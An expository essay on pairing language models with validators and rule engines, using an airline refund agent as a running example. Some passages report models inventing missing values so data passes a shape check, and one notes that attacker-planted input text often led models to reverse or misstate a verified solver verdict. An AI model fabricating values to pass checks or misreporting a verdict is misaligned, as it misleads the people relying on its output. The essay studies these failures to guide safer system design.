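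Many systems combine the two tools, and the result depends on which runs first. The W3C allows a validator to check data to which a reasoner has already added its inferences, which can prevent false alarms. For example, if a1 is an airline and every airline is a party, the reasoner adds that a1 is a party, and the shape accepts it. But if the reasoner also applies the range axiom, it adds that the storm is a party, and the validator accepts the storm too. To keep the check effective, developers have to put the range condition only in the shape, not in the axioms the reasoner applies.

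### Contradiction, mismatch and unknown

An agent's software needs to distinguish three results rather than treat them all as "failed". A *contradiction* means that the facts and axioms cannot all be true. A *mismatch* means that the data lack the form a shape requires. SkyJet's missing type is a mismatch, though every statement in the data may still be true. A claim is *unknown* if neither it nor its negation follows from the axioms and facts. For example, if the airline's payment records might be incomplete, whether someone has already repaid K7 is unknown.

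The refund agent should respond differently to each result. If there is a contradiction about who cancelled K7, it should stop and pass the case to a person, or look for evidence that settles it. If there is a mismatch, it can often look up the missing value. If a claim is unknown, the agent waits, because it pays only when the permission is entailed.

A validator can also fail to finish, for instance if it runs out of memory. Under the W3C's definition, data conforms to a shape only if the validator found no violation and reported no failure. An agent's developers should apply the same rule, because software that looks only for violations will treat a crashed check as a passed one.

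### Finding the statements that clash

Knowing only that an ontology with thousands of statements is inconsistent is not much help to someone who has to fix it. Reasoners can narrow the problem down to a justification, which *Planning with OWL-DL Ontologies (Extended Version)* (2024) defines as an inconsistent set of statements from the ontology that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed.

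For the dispute over K7, the justification has six members:

- cancelledBy(K7, a1)
- cancelledBy(K7, p1)
- Airline(a1)
- Passenger(p1)
- the axiom that at most one party cancels a booking
- the axiom that nothing is both an airline and a passenger

Removing any one of them makes the rest consistent. The fact that K7 is a booking is not on the list because it does not contribute to the clash.

*Axiom Pinpointing* (2020) gives a simple algorithm for finding one justification. The program removes the statements one at a time, tests whether the clash remains, and puts the statement back if it doesn't. The statements left at the end are a justification. This takes one test per statement. When there are several justifications, the order of the tests determines which one the program finds. Finding all of them by trying every subset takes exponentially many tests, more than a million for 20 statements.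 Better algorithms exist, but according to *Union and Intersection of all Justifications* (2021), finding all justifications is not feasible in general, even for ontologies in a deliberately simple description logic.

To repair an ontology completely, someone has to remove a hitting set, which is a set containing at least one statement from every justification. The smallest hitting set may be a bad choice. Suppose the data also list both p1 and a second airline, a2, as having cancelled another booking, K8. Both clashes depend on the fact that p1 is a passenger, so deleting that one fact removes both. The data are then consistent but less accurate than before, because the reasoner infers that p1, a1 and a2 are all the same airline.

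SHACL reports are more specific than a verdict of "inconsistent", but they are terse and technical. *xpSHACL* (Publio and Labra Gayo, 2025) builds a tree of the logical steps behind each violation, and a language model then rewrites it in plain language. The tree comes from the validator's rules, so a reader can check the model's explanation against it.

### Sending the error back to the model

A SHACL validator must not change the data it checks, so repair is a separate step. For K7, deleting either cancellation makes the facts consistent, so logic alone does not determine which one to delete. The refund rule gives the customer the money only if the airline's cancellation remains.

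An older approach is to make the smallest change that works. *A SHACL-based Data Consistency Solution for Contract Compliance Verification (Extended Paper)* (2025) uses a program that computes the fewest triples to add and delete so that the data satisfy every shape. Lin and Fierro (2025), in *A Formal Diagnostic Framework for Graph Repair Systems*, tested a program of this kind on descriptions of building equipment into which they had introduced errors, and it removed the violation in 140 of 144 cases. But several repairs are often equally small, and the program they tested takes the first one it finds. Lin and Fierro give the example of a conference schedule in which paper submission ends on 10 October but reviewing begins on 8 October. Either starting the reviews later or closing submissions earlier would satisfy the schema, and only the organisers know which date is wrong.

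Newer systems return the violation to a language model and ask for a correction. *OntoLogX* (Cotti, Drago and colleagues, 2025) uses such a loop to turn lines of computer security logs into triples. A program checks the format of the triples, then checks them against the SHACL shapes, then checks a few other conditions, such as that each log line yields exactly one event. The model gets up to three attempts to correct them. If the result is still invalid, the system stores nothing for that line.

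Cotti and colleagues tested eight models on 50 log lines with hand-made reference answers. Few of the graphs violated the shapes even without a correction loop, apparently because the prompt already described the ontology well. The loop reduced violations further and made the extracted triples more accurate, but showing the model similar, correctly annotated log lines improved accuracy more. This would make sense if most of the remaining errors were wrong or missing triples that violated no shape, because a violation report doesn't list those.

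*ANCHOR* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extracts facts from reports on cyberattacks, using an ontology with 419 classes. It also allows three retries, but it keeps an item that still fails and attaches a warning. Of its 3,665 items, 5.2% broke the ontology's formal rules, compared with 43.9% for the best of three earlier systems. The comparison favours ANCHOR, since the other systems had no validation step and ANCHOR had corrected its output against the same kind of rules as the final test. Its accuracy was much lower than its conformity to the rules. On the same ontology, it scored an F1 of 0.73 for assigning entities to classes and 0.52 for choosing relations, with partial credit for near misses.

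Discarding invalid facts is safer for an agent that makes payments, because they then can't be used to support a payment. Keeping them with a warning preserves information an analyst may find valuable, but it protects an agent only if the software that authorises the action reads the warning.

### Can a repair invent the missing value?

Missing required values made up a large part of the violations in all three of the earlier systems that ANCHOR outperformed. A typical example is a piece of malware listed without the required hash algorithm, the method used to compute the file's digital fingerprint. A report on an attack may not mention the algorithm, so a model that receives an error message telling it to supply one might make it up. A shape that requires at least one value accepts any value of the right type, so the made-up value would pass the next validation and the missing information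 would no longer be flagged.

In the refund example, the airline might require a date for every cancellation because its policy sets a deadline for claims. If the customer's message gives no date, the model could write today's date. The shape would accept it, and a late claim might then look valid.

In *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models*, Beer, Klochko and d'Aquin (2026) give the repair model the original documents along with the violation report. Their database describes 49 machine-learning models that predict how atoms interact. The entry for one of them, AlchemBERT, did not name the dataset used in its first stage of training, although a shape required at least one. The repair model added a dataset called mp_2022, and the violation disappeared. Validation confirms that the entry now names a dataset, but can't show whether it is the right one. Beer and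 colleagues acknowledge that their loop does not guarantee factual correctness, and they had no reference answers to measure it against.

A larger experiment, in *Selective Retrieval Routing for Multi-Violation Knowledge Graph Repair* (Lin, Fierro and colleagues, 2026), did have reference answers. The team took valid descriptions of two buildings' heating and ventilation systems, deleted or changed some of the triples, and asked an agent built on the open model Gemma-4-31B to repair them. The schema contains 1,782 constraints. The agent produced a valid description in all but six of 960 runs. In half of the runs, it had access to a second agent that could search documents about the building, such as equipment lists and drawings.

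The documents brought the repairs much closer to the original descriptions. For one building, they raised F1 by a median of 0.357 on errors about physical facts, such as what a sensor measures, and 77 of 80 cases improved. They barely changed validity, since nearly every repair was valid with or without them. Passing the schema's 1,782 constraints is therefore weak evidence that a repair is right.

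Access to documents also did harm. On errors about how the ontology represents connections, F1 for the same building fell by a median of 0.126, and 67 of 80 cases got worse. In one of these tasks, a damper (a valve that controls airflow) had lost its link to a connection point that was still in the data. Without the documents, the agent searched for "Damper 14" and found the connection point. With them, it learned that the damper's inlet was a return-air duct, searched for that phrase instead, found nothing and created a new connection point. This is the kind of invention we would expect from the objection, although the document was accurate. For the other building, access to documents produced small median gains on all types of error. Lin and colleagues then trained a program to decide when to allow access, and in five of six sets of tests, using the program produced better repairs than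 never allowing access.

A stricter answer to the objection is to tie every repaired value to a passage in the source. Beer and colleagues already require evidence during extraction. When their model records that a network has seven layers, it must also quote the paper or say where in it the number appears. The system stores this evidence with the triple. A repair loop could likewise reject any new value without a supporting passage. This would stop a model from making up a cancellation date, but the model could still quote the date of the flight instead.

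The loop also needs a way to end without a value. If the model can answer "not stated in the source", it should be less likely to guess, and the refund agent can look for the date in the booking system or ask the customer. Looking up the date with ordinary software is better still, because then no language model has to supply it.

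## What does chaining rules add, and how do errors spread along a chain?

The reasoner needs more than one rule in the refund ontology to get from the customer's message to a payment. It has to derive that K7 is refundable, then use that conclusion as a premise of the payment rule. This is called rule chaining, and a program can do it in two directions.

### Forward from the facts, backward from the goal

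Forward chaining starts from the facts. In each round, the engine finds every rule whose premises hold and adds the conclusions to the facts. It stops when a round adds nothing new. Datalog, a small rule language from the 1970s that some developers now use to write policies for agents, usually works this way. For K7, the engine starts with Booking(K7), Airline(a1), cancelledBy(K7, a1) and payment records that contain no repayment.

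| Round | Premises that hold | New conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Airline(a1); cancelledBy(K7, a1) | Party(a1); Refundable(K7) |
| 2 | Refundable(K7); no repayment of K7 | MayPayOut(K7) |
| 3 | The same as before | None, so the engine stops |

Plain Datalog always stops, because its rules can only combine names that already occur in the data, and there are finitely many combinations. Unlike an OWL reasoner, it can't infer that an unnamed passenger exists.

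Backward chaining starts from a goal, here MayPayOut(K7), and looks for a rule that could prove it. The payment rule proves it if K7 is refundable and nobody has repaid it. Refundable(K7) then becomes a new goal, which requires an airline that cancelled K7, and the facts list a1 as one. Finally, the program searches for a repayment and finds none, so the original goal succeeds. Prolog, the language from which Datalog derives, works this way. *Euclid-MCP* (2026) describes a Prolog server that a language model can call, so the deduction happens outside the model.

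Backward chaining tries to prove only what the goal depends on. It never concludes that a1 is a party, because the permission to pay doesn't depend on that fact. It can therefore miss a contradiction elsewhere in the data, so developers who use it should query for contradictions separately.

Either method can record how it reached its conclusion. The record is a proof tree, with the conclusion at the top and the evidence at the ends of the branches:

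- MayPayOut(K7), by the payment rule
  - Refundable(K7), by the refund rule
    - cancelledBy(K7, a1), from the message ("The airline cancelled booking K7")
    - Airline(a1), from the message ("The airline")
  - No repayment of K7, from the payment records, which the airline treats as complete

An auditor can read this without knowing any logic, and can see that the payment depends on the customer's word and on the completeness of the records. The tree is much less useful if it doesn't give sources for the facts at its ends. *NeSy-RAG* (2026) criticises an earlier system for presenting Prolog's execution traces as explanations without tracing the facts and rules to the documents behind them. Some trees are too large to read. In *Provenance for Large-scale Datalog* (2019), trees from the analysis of real software could be more than 200 levels high, so the tool shows users fragments of a tree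 on request. A refund policy would produce far smaller trees.

Rules also make it easy to stop a model from writing the verdict directly. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting a model write only facts that no rule can conclude. The refund agent's model could then write cancelledBy(K7, a1), but Refundable(K7) and MayPayOut(K7) could enter only through a rule. The model could still write cancelledBy(K7, a1) when it is false.

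### A conflict several steps away

The longer version of the customer's message says that the airline "still hasn't paid me back". Suppose the airline's records show that K7 replaced an earlier booking, K5, that K5 had replaced K3, and that the airline repaid K3. The customer paid only once, so the staff have added a rule that a repayment also counts for the replacement booking:

replaces(x, y) ∧ Repaid(y) → Repaid(x)

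The engine derives Repaid(K5) and then Repaid(K7), which contradicts the customer's statement. (Plain Datalog has no negative facts, so a developer would store that statement under a relation such as *ReportedUnpaid* and add a constraint that no booking is both reported unpaid and repaid.) Checking each fact separately would miss the conflict, because every fact has the right types and the payment records contain no entry for K7. As with the dispute over who cancelled K7, the contradiction doesn't show which statement is wrong. The customer may be lying, or the payment for K3 may have covered only a baggage fee, in which case the rule is too crude.

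The rule works for any number of rebookings because it can use its own conclusions, but this can also keep backward chaining from stopping. If a clerk mistakenly records K5 and K7 as replacing each other, a simple Prolog program can go back and forth between them forever. Forward chaining still stops, and so do Prolog systems that keep a table of the goals they have already tried.

Language models can follow such chains too, but they sometimes skip a link. Li and colleagues wrote 240 legal questions that require two to four steps. In some of them, a link in the middle is missing, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The model K3 answered 87.9% correctly when it did the reasoning itself with the relevant material in its prompt, and 98.8% when it only extracted the facts and a solver applied the rules. On the questions with a missing link, it scored 75.8% without the solver and 99.2% with it.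 The researchers examined twelve of the wrong answers K3 gave without the solver, and in each one it had left out exactly one intermediate link.

### How a wrong fact travels

A solver applies rules without error, so most of the remaining risk comes from wrong facts and wrong rules. Suppose a verdict depends on five extracted facts, each of which is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all five are right with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Even if the errors aren't independent, the union bound says that the probability of at least one wrong fact is at most 5 × 5% = 25%, so all five are right at least 75% of the time. The best case is 95%, when the errors always occur together.

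| Extracted facts, each 95% reliable | All right if errors are independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 75% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% | 95% |

The same bound holds for the conclusion. A valid argument can have a false conclusion only if at least one premise is false, so the probability that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits this result to Patrick Suppes, who published it in 1966. The bound does not depend on the number of steps, so a conclusion drawn from one fact through twenty reliable rules is as trustworthy as that fact. If a single rule has twenty uncertain premises, its conclusion may be too unreliable to use. Rules that might be wrong count as premises, as does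 the assumption that the payment records are complete.

A conclusion can also be correct when a premise is wrong. The simplest case is a premise that the proof doesn't use. If the model extracts the wrong date for K7's cancellation and no rule mentions dates, the verdict is the same. Sometimes the rule still applies despite the error. If the model names the wrong airline, K7 is still refundable, although the agent may send the claim to the wrong company.

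The conclusion may also be reachable by a second route. Suppose the message and the booking record both show that the airline cancelled K7, and each is wrong 5% of the time. The conclusion fails only if both are wrong, which happens 0.25% of the time if their errors are independent and at most 5% of the time in any case. The simple sum would give 10%. Adams and Levine proved a sharper bound in 1975. It gives full weight to a premise the conclusion requires, half weight to each of two premises that can replace each other, and no weight to an irrelevant one.

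Finally, the conclusion may be true for a reason that isn't in the proof. The customer may have cancelled K7 but be entitled to a refund anyway, because the airline had moved the flight by eight hours. The payment is then correct, but an auditor would still want to know that the proof tree is wrong.

Errors in the facts extracted from one message are unlikely to be independent, because the same model extracts them all. If the model misunderstands who "the airline" is, it gets every fact about the airline wrong. Shared errors also limit what developers gain by running the extraction twice and answering only when both runs agree. On the 240 legal questions, this policy gave 233 answers, all correct. It avoided two wrong answers that a single extraction gave, but left six more questions unanswered.

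It worked less well on ContractNLI, the dataset of non-disclosure agreements, where 252 of a DeepSeek model's wrong answers survived because both runs agreed on them. Li and colleagues then had the model recheck the facts against the contract, which removed 63 of these but also 51 correct answers. With another model, Seed, the recheck removed 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 correct ones. A model that misreads a clause when extracting facts may well misread it again when checking them.

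### Exceptions

If no premise contains a "not", an omitted fact can only remove conclusions, and an invented fact can only add them. Such rules can't express exceptions, because adding a fact never removes a conclusion. Suppose the airline owes no refund to a customer who has accepted a voucher. If the staff add the rule AcceptedVoucher(x) → ¬Refundable(x), a voucher for K7 makes the booking both refundable and not refundable, which is a contradiction rather than the exception the staff wanted.

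Negation as failure solves this by treating a statement as false when the program can't prove it. The staff can rewrite the refund rule as follows, with "not" meaning "there is no proof that":

cancelledBy(x, y) ∧ Airline(y) ∧ not AcceptedVoucher(x) → Refundable(x)

K7 is now refundable until someone records a voucher. Logicians call reasoning non-monotonic when a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives medical diagnosis as an example, since doctors revise a diagnosis when new findings arrive.

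However, an omission can now cause a payment. If the customer doesn't mention the voucher and the program looks only at the message, the agent pays. Negation as failure, like any closed-world reading, is therefore safer with the airline's own records than with facts extracted from an email.

The same danger arises when a program treats "no violation found" as a pass. A worked example in Leanpub's *LLM Logic Guardrails* uses Prolog to check a model's investment advice. One rule lets clients over 65 hold at most 30% of their money in shares and cryptocurrency. The program collects every violation it can prove and accepts the advice if the list is empty. But if the model leaves out the client's age, the program can't prove a violation of this rule, and a 70-year-old could end up with 90% in shares. A separate rule requiring the age would prevent this.

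The order in which an engine applies rules also matters when a rule depends on the absence of a fact. In the rebooking example, a naive engine would derive Refundable(K7) and Repaid(K5) in the first round. In the second, it would derive both Repaid(K7) and MayPayOut(K7), because it had not yet found a repayment of K7 when the round began. Datalog engines avoid this by deriving all repayments before they apply any rule that depends on the absence of one. That is impossible when two rules each depend on the absence of the other's conclusion, as in "offer a voucher unless a refund is due" and "a refund is due unless we offer a voucher". Many engines reject such a pair, while others return "unknown" or report two possible outcomes. *DatalogBench* (2026) advises particular caution with negation and recursion when a language model writes the rules, because the program may look plausible and still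 derive too much.

Defeasible rules offer another way to write exceptions. Each rule holds by default, and a ranking determines which one wins when two conflict:

1. If the voucher never arrived, the booking is refundable.
2. If the customer accepted a voucher, the booking is not refundable.
3. If an airline cancelled the booking, it is refundable.

When rules conflict, the higher-ranked one applies, so a customer whose voucher got lost receives a refund. The staff can add another exception without rewriting the general rule, and the list resembles how people write policies and laws. But the staff have to rank the rules correctly. If two conflicting rules have no ranking, a cautious system draws neither conclusion.

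In 1986, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published a translation of the British Nationality Act into Prolog, using negation as failure to handle exceptions. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested whether language models can apply such rules directly. One test used an invented law on certifying spacecraft, with exceptions to exceptions. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right and got the other seven wrong in all ten further attempts at each. A prompt that addressed the problem reduced wrongful rejections from seven to four but added 20 wrongful approvals.

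By April, most of these failures had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. Newer models may handle such rules easily. The authors, whose company Aethis develops a rule engine, argue that a business can't rely on accuracy that changes without notice. A rule engine gives the same answer whenever the rules and facts are the same. The Aethis engine's perfect score on the 225 scenarios is weaker evidence, because they scored it against the same formal rules that it executes.

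### When the facts contradict each other

In classical logic, a contradiction entails every statement, a property known as explosion. If the data contain both Repaid(K7) and ¬Repaid(K7), for example, they entail any unrelated claim, such as "the agent may pay out every booking".

1. K7 has been repaid.
2. So either K7 has been repaid or the agent may pay out every booking, because an "or" statement needs only one true part.
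3. K7 has not been repaid.
4. So the agent may pay out every booking.

The definition of entailment leads to the same result. When the axioms and facts contradict each other, they cannot all be true in any situation, so no conclusion has a counterexample. A reasoner that proves a claim by adding its negation and looking for an inconsistency will then prove every claim.

Plain Datalog doesn't derive every statement from a contradiction, because it adds only the conclusions of rules that somebody has written. But it detects a contradiction only if somebody has written a constraint for it. Without one, it may go on to use a false fact.

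For a payment, the safest response is to stop and report the conflict. Stopping is impractical if a mistake in one customer's booking blocks every refund, so developers may load only the records relevant to the request, at the risk of leaving out evidence. They can also repair the data first. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) points out that, in general, no algorithm can find every contradiction, so some may go undetected and produce false answers.

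In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction does not entail every statement. Nuel Belnap proposed a well-known version in the 1970s for computers that receive information from several sources. A statement can be true, false, both or neither, depending on the information received. The statement about K7's repayment would be "both", and the conflict would not affect an unrelated booking. The logic doesn't determine whether the airline should pay for K7, so the agent still needs a policy for statements that are "both".

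Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, put a language model inside such a logic. In most systems described so far, the model translates text and a reasoner works on the result. Here the reasoner queries the model about basic statements, such as "Valium is addictive". One query tests whether the model can verify the statement and another tests whether it can refute it, and the two answers give one of Belnap's four values. The program stores each value so that it can't change during a proof.

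The logic provably remains sound and complete, meaning that the reasoner derives exactly what follows from its premises. These properties hold for any assignment of values to the basic statements, including a wrong one, so the proof does not show that the model's answers are true.

To measure that, the researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two factual benchmarks. Asking both questions raised the average F1 score by about 0.06 compared with simply asking whether the answer was correct. But the models gave a definite verdict on only about 54% of the pairs, and the score covers only those, so some of the gain may come from skipping hard questions. When the models gave no verdict, it was more often because they had both verified and refuted the answer than because they had done neither.

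An extended version from 2026 adds a working reasoner and tests it on drug safety. The researchers wrote 28 rules, some deliberately false, and 200 facts about medicines. Forward chaining produced 712 further statements. GPT-4o's answers contradicted 92 statements, including the conclusion that each of 25 opioids is non-addictive. One false rule can produce a false conclusion for every drug it covers. The reasoner kept working despite the contradictions and listed them. GPT-4o's outside knowledge helped here, because an ordinary consistency check would not find a false rule that agrees with all the others.

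The errors were on easy questions, since it is common knowledge that opioids are addictive. The researchers leave a full error analysis to future work. The method also depends on what the model learned in training. Allen and colleagues note that a model can neither verify nor refute a claim about an unknown "compound7". Nor could it check a claim about booking K7, unless the program gave it the airline's records.

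## What does a passed check prove about the world?

A reasoner compares statements with other statements and has no access to the airport or the customer's bank account. Its verdicts therefore prove only a limited amount about the world, and the limits differ between the three main verdicts.

| Verdict | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The axioms and facts entail the claim | If all of them are true, the claim is true | Whether all of them are true |
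| The axioms and facts are consistent | At least one possible situation makes all of them true | Whether the actual situation does |
| The axioms and facts are inconsistent | At least one of them is false | Which one, and whether it is a fact or an axiom |

An entailed claim is true in every situation where the axioms and facts are true, so it is true in the actual world if they are. A consistency check shows only that the claim is true in at least one such situation, which may never have happened.

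An inconsistency proves that something is wrong, since true statements can't contradict each other, but the error may be in an axiom. Suppose the airline cancels booking K7 at 9:00, and the passenger, who hasn't seen the notice, cancels it online at 9:05. Both cancellations happened, so the axiom that at most one party cancels a given booking is false. Real ontologies contain false axioms too, and some contradict their own data.

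The verdicts "entailed" and "inconsistent" can be trusted if the reasoner is sound, meaning it never derives anything that does not follow. "Consistent" means the reasoner found no contradiction, so that verdict can be trusted only if the reasoner would have found any contradiction that existed.

### Why a failure is more informative than a pass

Suppose a model has to answer whether an airline cancelled K7, whether the customer turned down the voucher, and whether K7 is refundable. The only axiom is that K7 is refundable if an airline cancelled it and the customer turned down the voucher.

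| p | q | r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | pass |
| yes | yes | no | **fail** |
| yes | no | yes | pass |
| yes | no | no | pass |
| no | yes | yes | pass |
| no | yes | no | pass |
| no | no | yes | pass |
| no | no | no | pass |

Seven of the eight possible combinations of answers pass the check, but only one is correct. A model that chose each answer by coin toss would get all three right one time in eight, and passing the check would raise that chance only to one in seven. If the answers fail the check and the rule is true, at least one of them must be wrong.

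Real models do better than coin tosses, so suppose each answer is independently right 95% of the time. All three are then right 86% of the time. If the true answers are all "yes", the check rejects about a third of the wrong combinations, and a pass raises the probability that all three answers are right to 90%. If the true answers are all "no", it rejects less than 2% of the wrong combinations, because the model breaks the rule only when it gets both p and q wrong and r right.

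A pass therefore proves more when the axioms exclude more of the model's likely errors. If true axioms excluded seven of the eight combinations, a pass would settle all three questions. But a refund ontology can't specify who cancelled a booking, because that varies between bookings.

### A valid inference with a false conclusion

In the earlier example, a passenger cancelled K7 but wrote that the airline did. Suppose nothing else entitles the passenger to a refund. The model translates the message faithfully, every check passes, and the agent pays the refund.

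Logicians call an inference valid if no situation makes its premises true and its conclusion false. This inference is valid, but its conclusion is false because one of its premises is false. A better language model or a faster reasoner would not help, because neither the model nor the reasoner made a mistake. Checking the airline's booking record could expose the lie, as in the earlier dispute over K7, but only if the record is correct.

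### What has to hold from end to end

An entailed conclusion is true, and reaches the person or program that acts on it, if five conditions hold.

| Condition | How it could fail for K7 | What logic can certify |
|---|---|---|
| The source is true | The customer lies about who cancelled | Only that sources contradict each other, if they do |
| The translation is faithful | The customer admits cancelling, and the model writes that the airline did | That two formulas are equivalent, but not what the customer meant |
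| The axioms are true and current | The airline changed its policy last week and nobody updated the rule | That the axioms don't contradict each other |
| The reasoner is sound | A bug produces a permission that doesn't follow | The whole condition, through a proof that a separate program checks |
| The verdict arrives unchanged | The reasoner finds no permission, and the model promises the customer a refund | The whole condition, if ordinary code passes on the verdict |

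The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a conclusion can be true by luck. The airline's own records count as a source, and the assumption that they are complete counts as an axiom. A conclusion can also become false between the check and the action. If the gate finds no repayment at 10:00 and a clerk repays K7 at 10:01, a transfer at 10:02 pays the customer twice.

Logic can fully certify only the reasoner's soundness and the delivery of the verdict. It can help with the translation, as in the grammar-based checker described earlier, but translation errors are still common enough to matter. The airline needs evidence from outside the logic, such as flight records or confirmation from a lawyer who has read the current policy, to establish that the source and the axioms are true.

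### Passing on the verdict

People who build such systems easily overlook the final condition, because the hard work seems finished once the reasoner has answered. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, describe the process in three steps:

1. *Formalise.* A language model turns a yes-or-no question q into a formula φ.
2. *Decide.* A solver returns a verdict v, which is either "satisfiable" (some assignment of values makes φ true) or "unsatisfiable". It adds a certificate that a separate checker can test without trusting the solver.
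3. *Narrate.* A language model turns v into the answer a that the user reads.

A fixed function ρ (rho) converts the verdict v into an answer to the original question. If φ and ρ are faithful to the question and the solver is sound and complete, ρ(v) is the correct answer. But the user receives the model's sentence, a, instead of ρ(v). The certificate is a proof about φ, so it does not show whether a agrees with ρ(v).

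An error in the function ρ can reverse a decision even when the certificate is valid. If the solver proves the permission to pay for K7 by refuting ¬MayPayOut(K7), "unsatisfiable" means that the payment is allowed, and a developer who reads it as "no" would block the payment.

Huang and Deng also compare ways of catching a wrong narration. A program that compares the model's conclusion with ρ(v) catches every reversal. One that compares only the restated verdict with v misses an answer such as "The solver found no permission to pay, but your refund is approved." One that checks only whether the answer is self-consistent misses an answer that gets both the verdict and the conclusion wrong. They prove that a program can catch every reversal without false alarms only if it can compute ρ(v). Such a program could send ρ(v) directly to the user, which they recommend.

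Models usually pass on a verdict correctly when nothing interferes. In a test with five small open models, four always did so and Llama 3.1 8B reversed the conclusion four times. But text an attacker planted in the input often led the models to reverse a verified conclusion.

In the refund example, the payment software can take the verdict directly from the reasoner, so the model cannot change it. If a model writes the email to the customer, however, it could misstate the verdict. The software could instead insert a fixed sentence, such as "We have refunded booking K7", and let the model write only the greeting and the apology. This works when the verdict determines the sentence, but not for a question such as "Will I get my money before the weekend?", which the verdict does not answer.

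### Russell on coherence and truth

Philosophers discussed the difference between consistency and truth long before automated reasoners existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* contrasts the correspondence theory, in which objective features of the world make a statement true, with the coherence theory, in which a statement's truth consists in how it fits with other statements.

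In "Truth and Falsehood", a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), the philosopher Bertrand Russell objects that more than one set of beliefs can be coherent. An imaginative novelist might invent a past for the world that fits everything we know but never happened. The belief that Charles I died on the scaffold is true because of an event in 1649, and the belief that he died in bed would be false however carefully someone formed it. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Russell wrote that a consistent fairy tale is different from truth, however elaborate it is.

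Russell calls two statements "coherent" when both may be true, which is what a consistency check tests. The lying customer is in the novelist's position but has a much easier task, because the customer has to fit only one sentence to six axioms and a few records, rather than an invented past to everything people know.

Russell's second objection is that coherence presupposes logic. "This tree is a beech" and "this tree is not a beech" are inconsistent only because a statement and its negation can't both be true. Without this law, no statements would be inconsistent, so a test of coherence cannot establish it. A reasoner's checks depend on its rules of inference in the same way, so they cannot establish those rules.

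Coherence is still useful. Russell calls it an important test of truth once a certain amount of truth is known, which is a good argument for loading reliable records before checking a customer's message. If the airline has good reason to trust its booking record, a contradiction is evidence that the customer's message is wrong, rather than just a sign that either the message or the record is.

### Proofs about programs

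Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to prove programs correct. In program verification, they specify what a program should do and prove that the program meets the specification. John McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, dates an early proof of this kind, by Alan Turing, to 1948.

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) begins with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Officials doubted the report, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, which the designers had not anticipated. A proof that the software met its specification would probably not have helped, because the specification would have omitted the moon too.

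Smith explains such failures with a diagram that has the computer on the left, a model in the middle and the world on the right. The model is the simplified picture of the world that the designers used to write both the program and the specification. Mathematical logic studies how a program relates to the model. Smith wrote that there was no theory at all of how the model relates to the world. A model has to leave things out to be usable, but actions take place in the real world, where the things it left out are still present. For example, some traffic lights detect cars by their metal and fail to detect bicycles.

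Smith therefore proposes calling the result of a proof "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", because it shows only that two formal descriptions are compatible. For example, suppose a program should split a number C into factors, and its specification requires numbers A and B with A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. This meets the specification, and somebody may have proved that the program always will, but the programmer wanted 2 and 7. If the programmer forbids 1 as a factor, the program may return −1 and −14. Smith adds that when a proof fails, there is no more reason to trust the specification than the program. The same is true when an ontology conflicts with a set of facts.

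Three years later, the philosopher James Fetzer argued more radically in *Program Verification* (1988) that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract structure, but only experience can show how a running program will behave, because it is a physical process. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". His main target was Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written in 1969 that pure deduction could in principle reveal all the consequences of executing a program.

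Fetzer's article provoked angry letters. In one, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), ten verification researchers called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They mainly objected that nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer replied that Hoare had done so in print, and distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract structures, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is never conclusive. Fetzer also denied having called verification useless, and said the complaint was about people who pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

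More measured replies appear in Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). Bevier and two colleagues argued that the gap between a physical logic gate and the mathematical function it computes is too small to matter, and that anyone who rejects such models must also reject physics. Dobson and Randell took a middle position. They wrote that the hypothesis that a program will execute correctly "can never be proven, only falsified", but that a proof does rule out certain kinds of errors.

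Barwise, a logician, thinks that both sides tend to confuse a model with the thing it models, which he calls the Fallacy of Identification. A theorem about the world has the form "if the axioms are true, then so is this". People usually can't prove the "if" part mathematically, but they can have good evidence for it. Models of computers are unusually good, because people designed the machines and know how they work. Models of a computer's surroundings and users are much worse, and Barwise considers modelling a computer or the solar system easy by comparison. For the refund agent, this suggests that faulty chips are a smaller concern than mistaken assumptions about customers, clerks and storms.

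The mathematician Richard Dudley then noticed that Barwise had quoted Hoare without the words "in any given environment". Barwise answered that "environment" is ambiguous. If it means the physical surroundings, Fetzer is right that no proof is possible. If it means a mathematical description of them, a proof is possible, but only as useful as the description is accurate.

Fetzer's claim that verification is impossible is too strong if verification means comparing a program with a specification. Ladkin (2019) briefly refutes it in *Fetzer*, a mailing-list post. Every program satisfies a specification that requires nothing, so anyone can verify any program against it in one step. The refutation works, but it also shows that a successful verification can mean very little. An ontology without disjointness axioms or other prohibitions is almost as undemanding as that specification.

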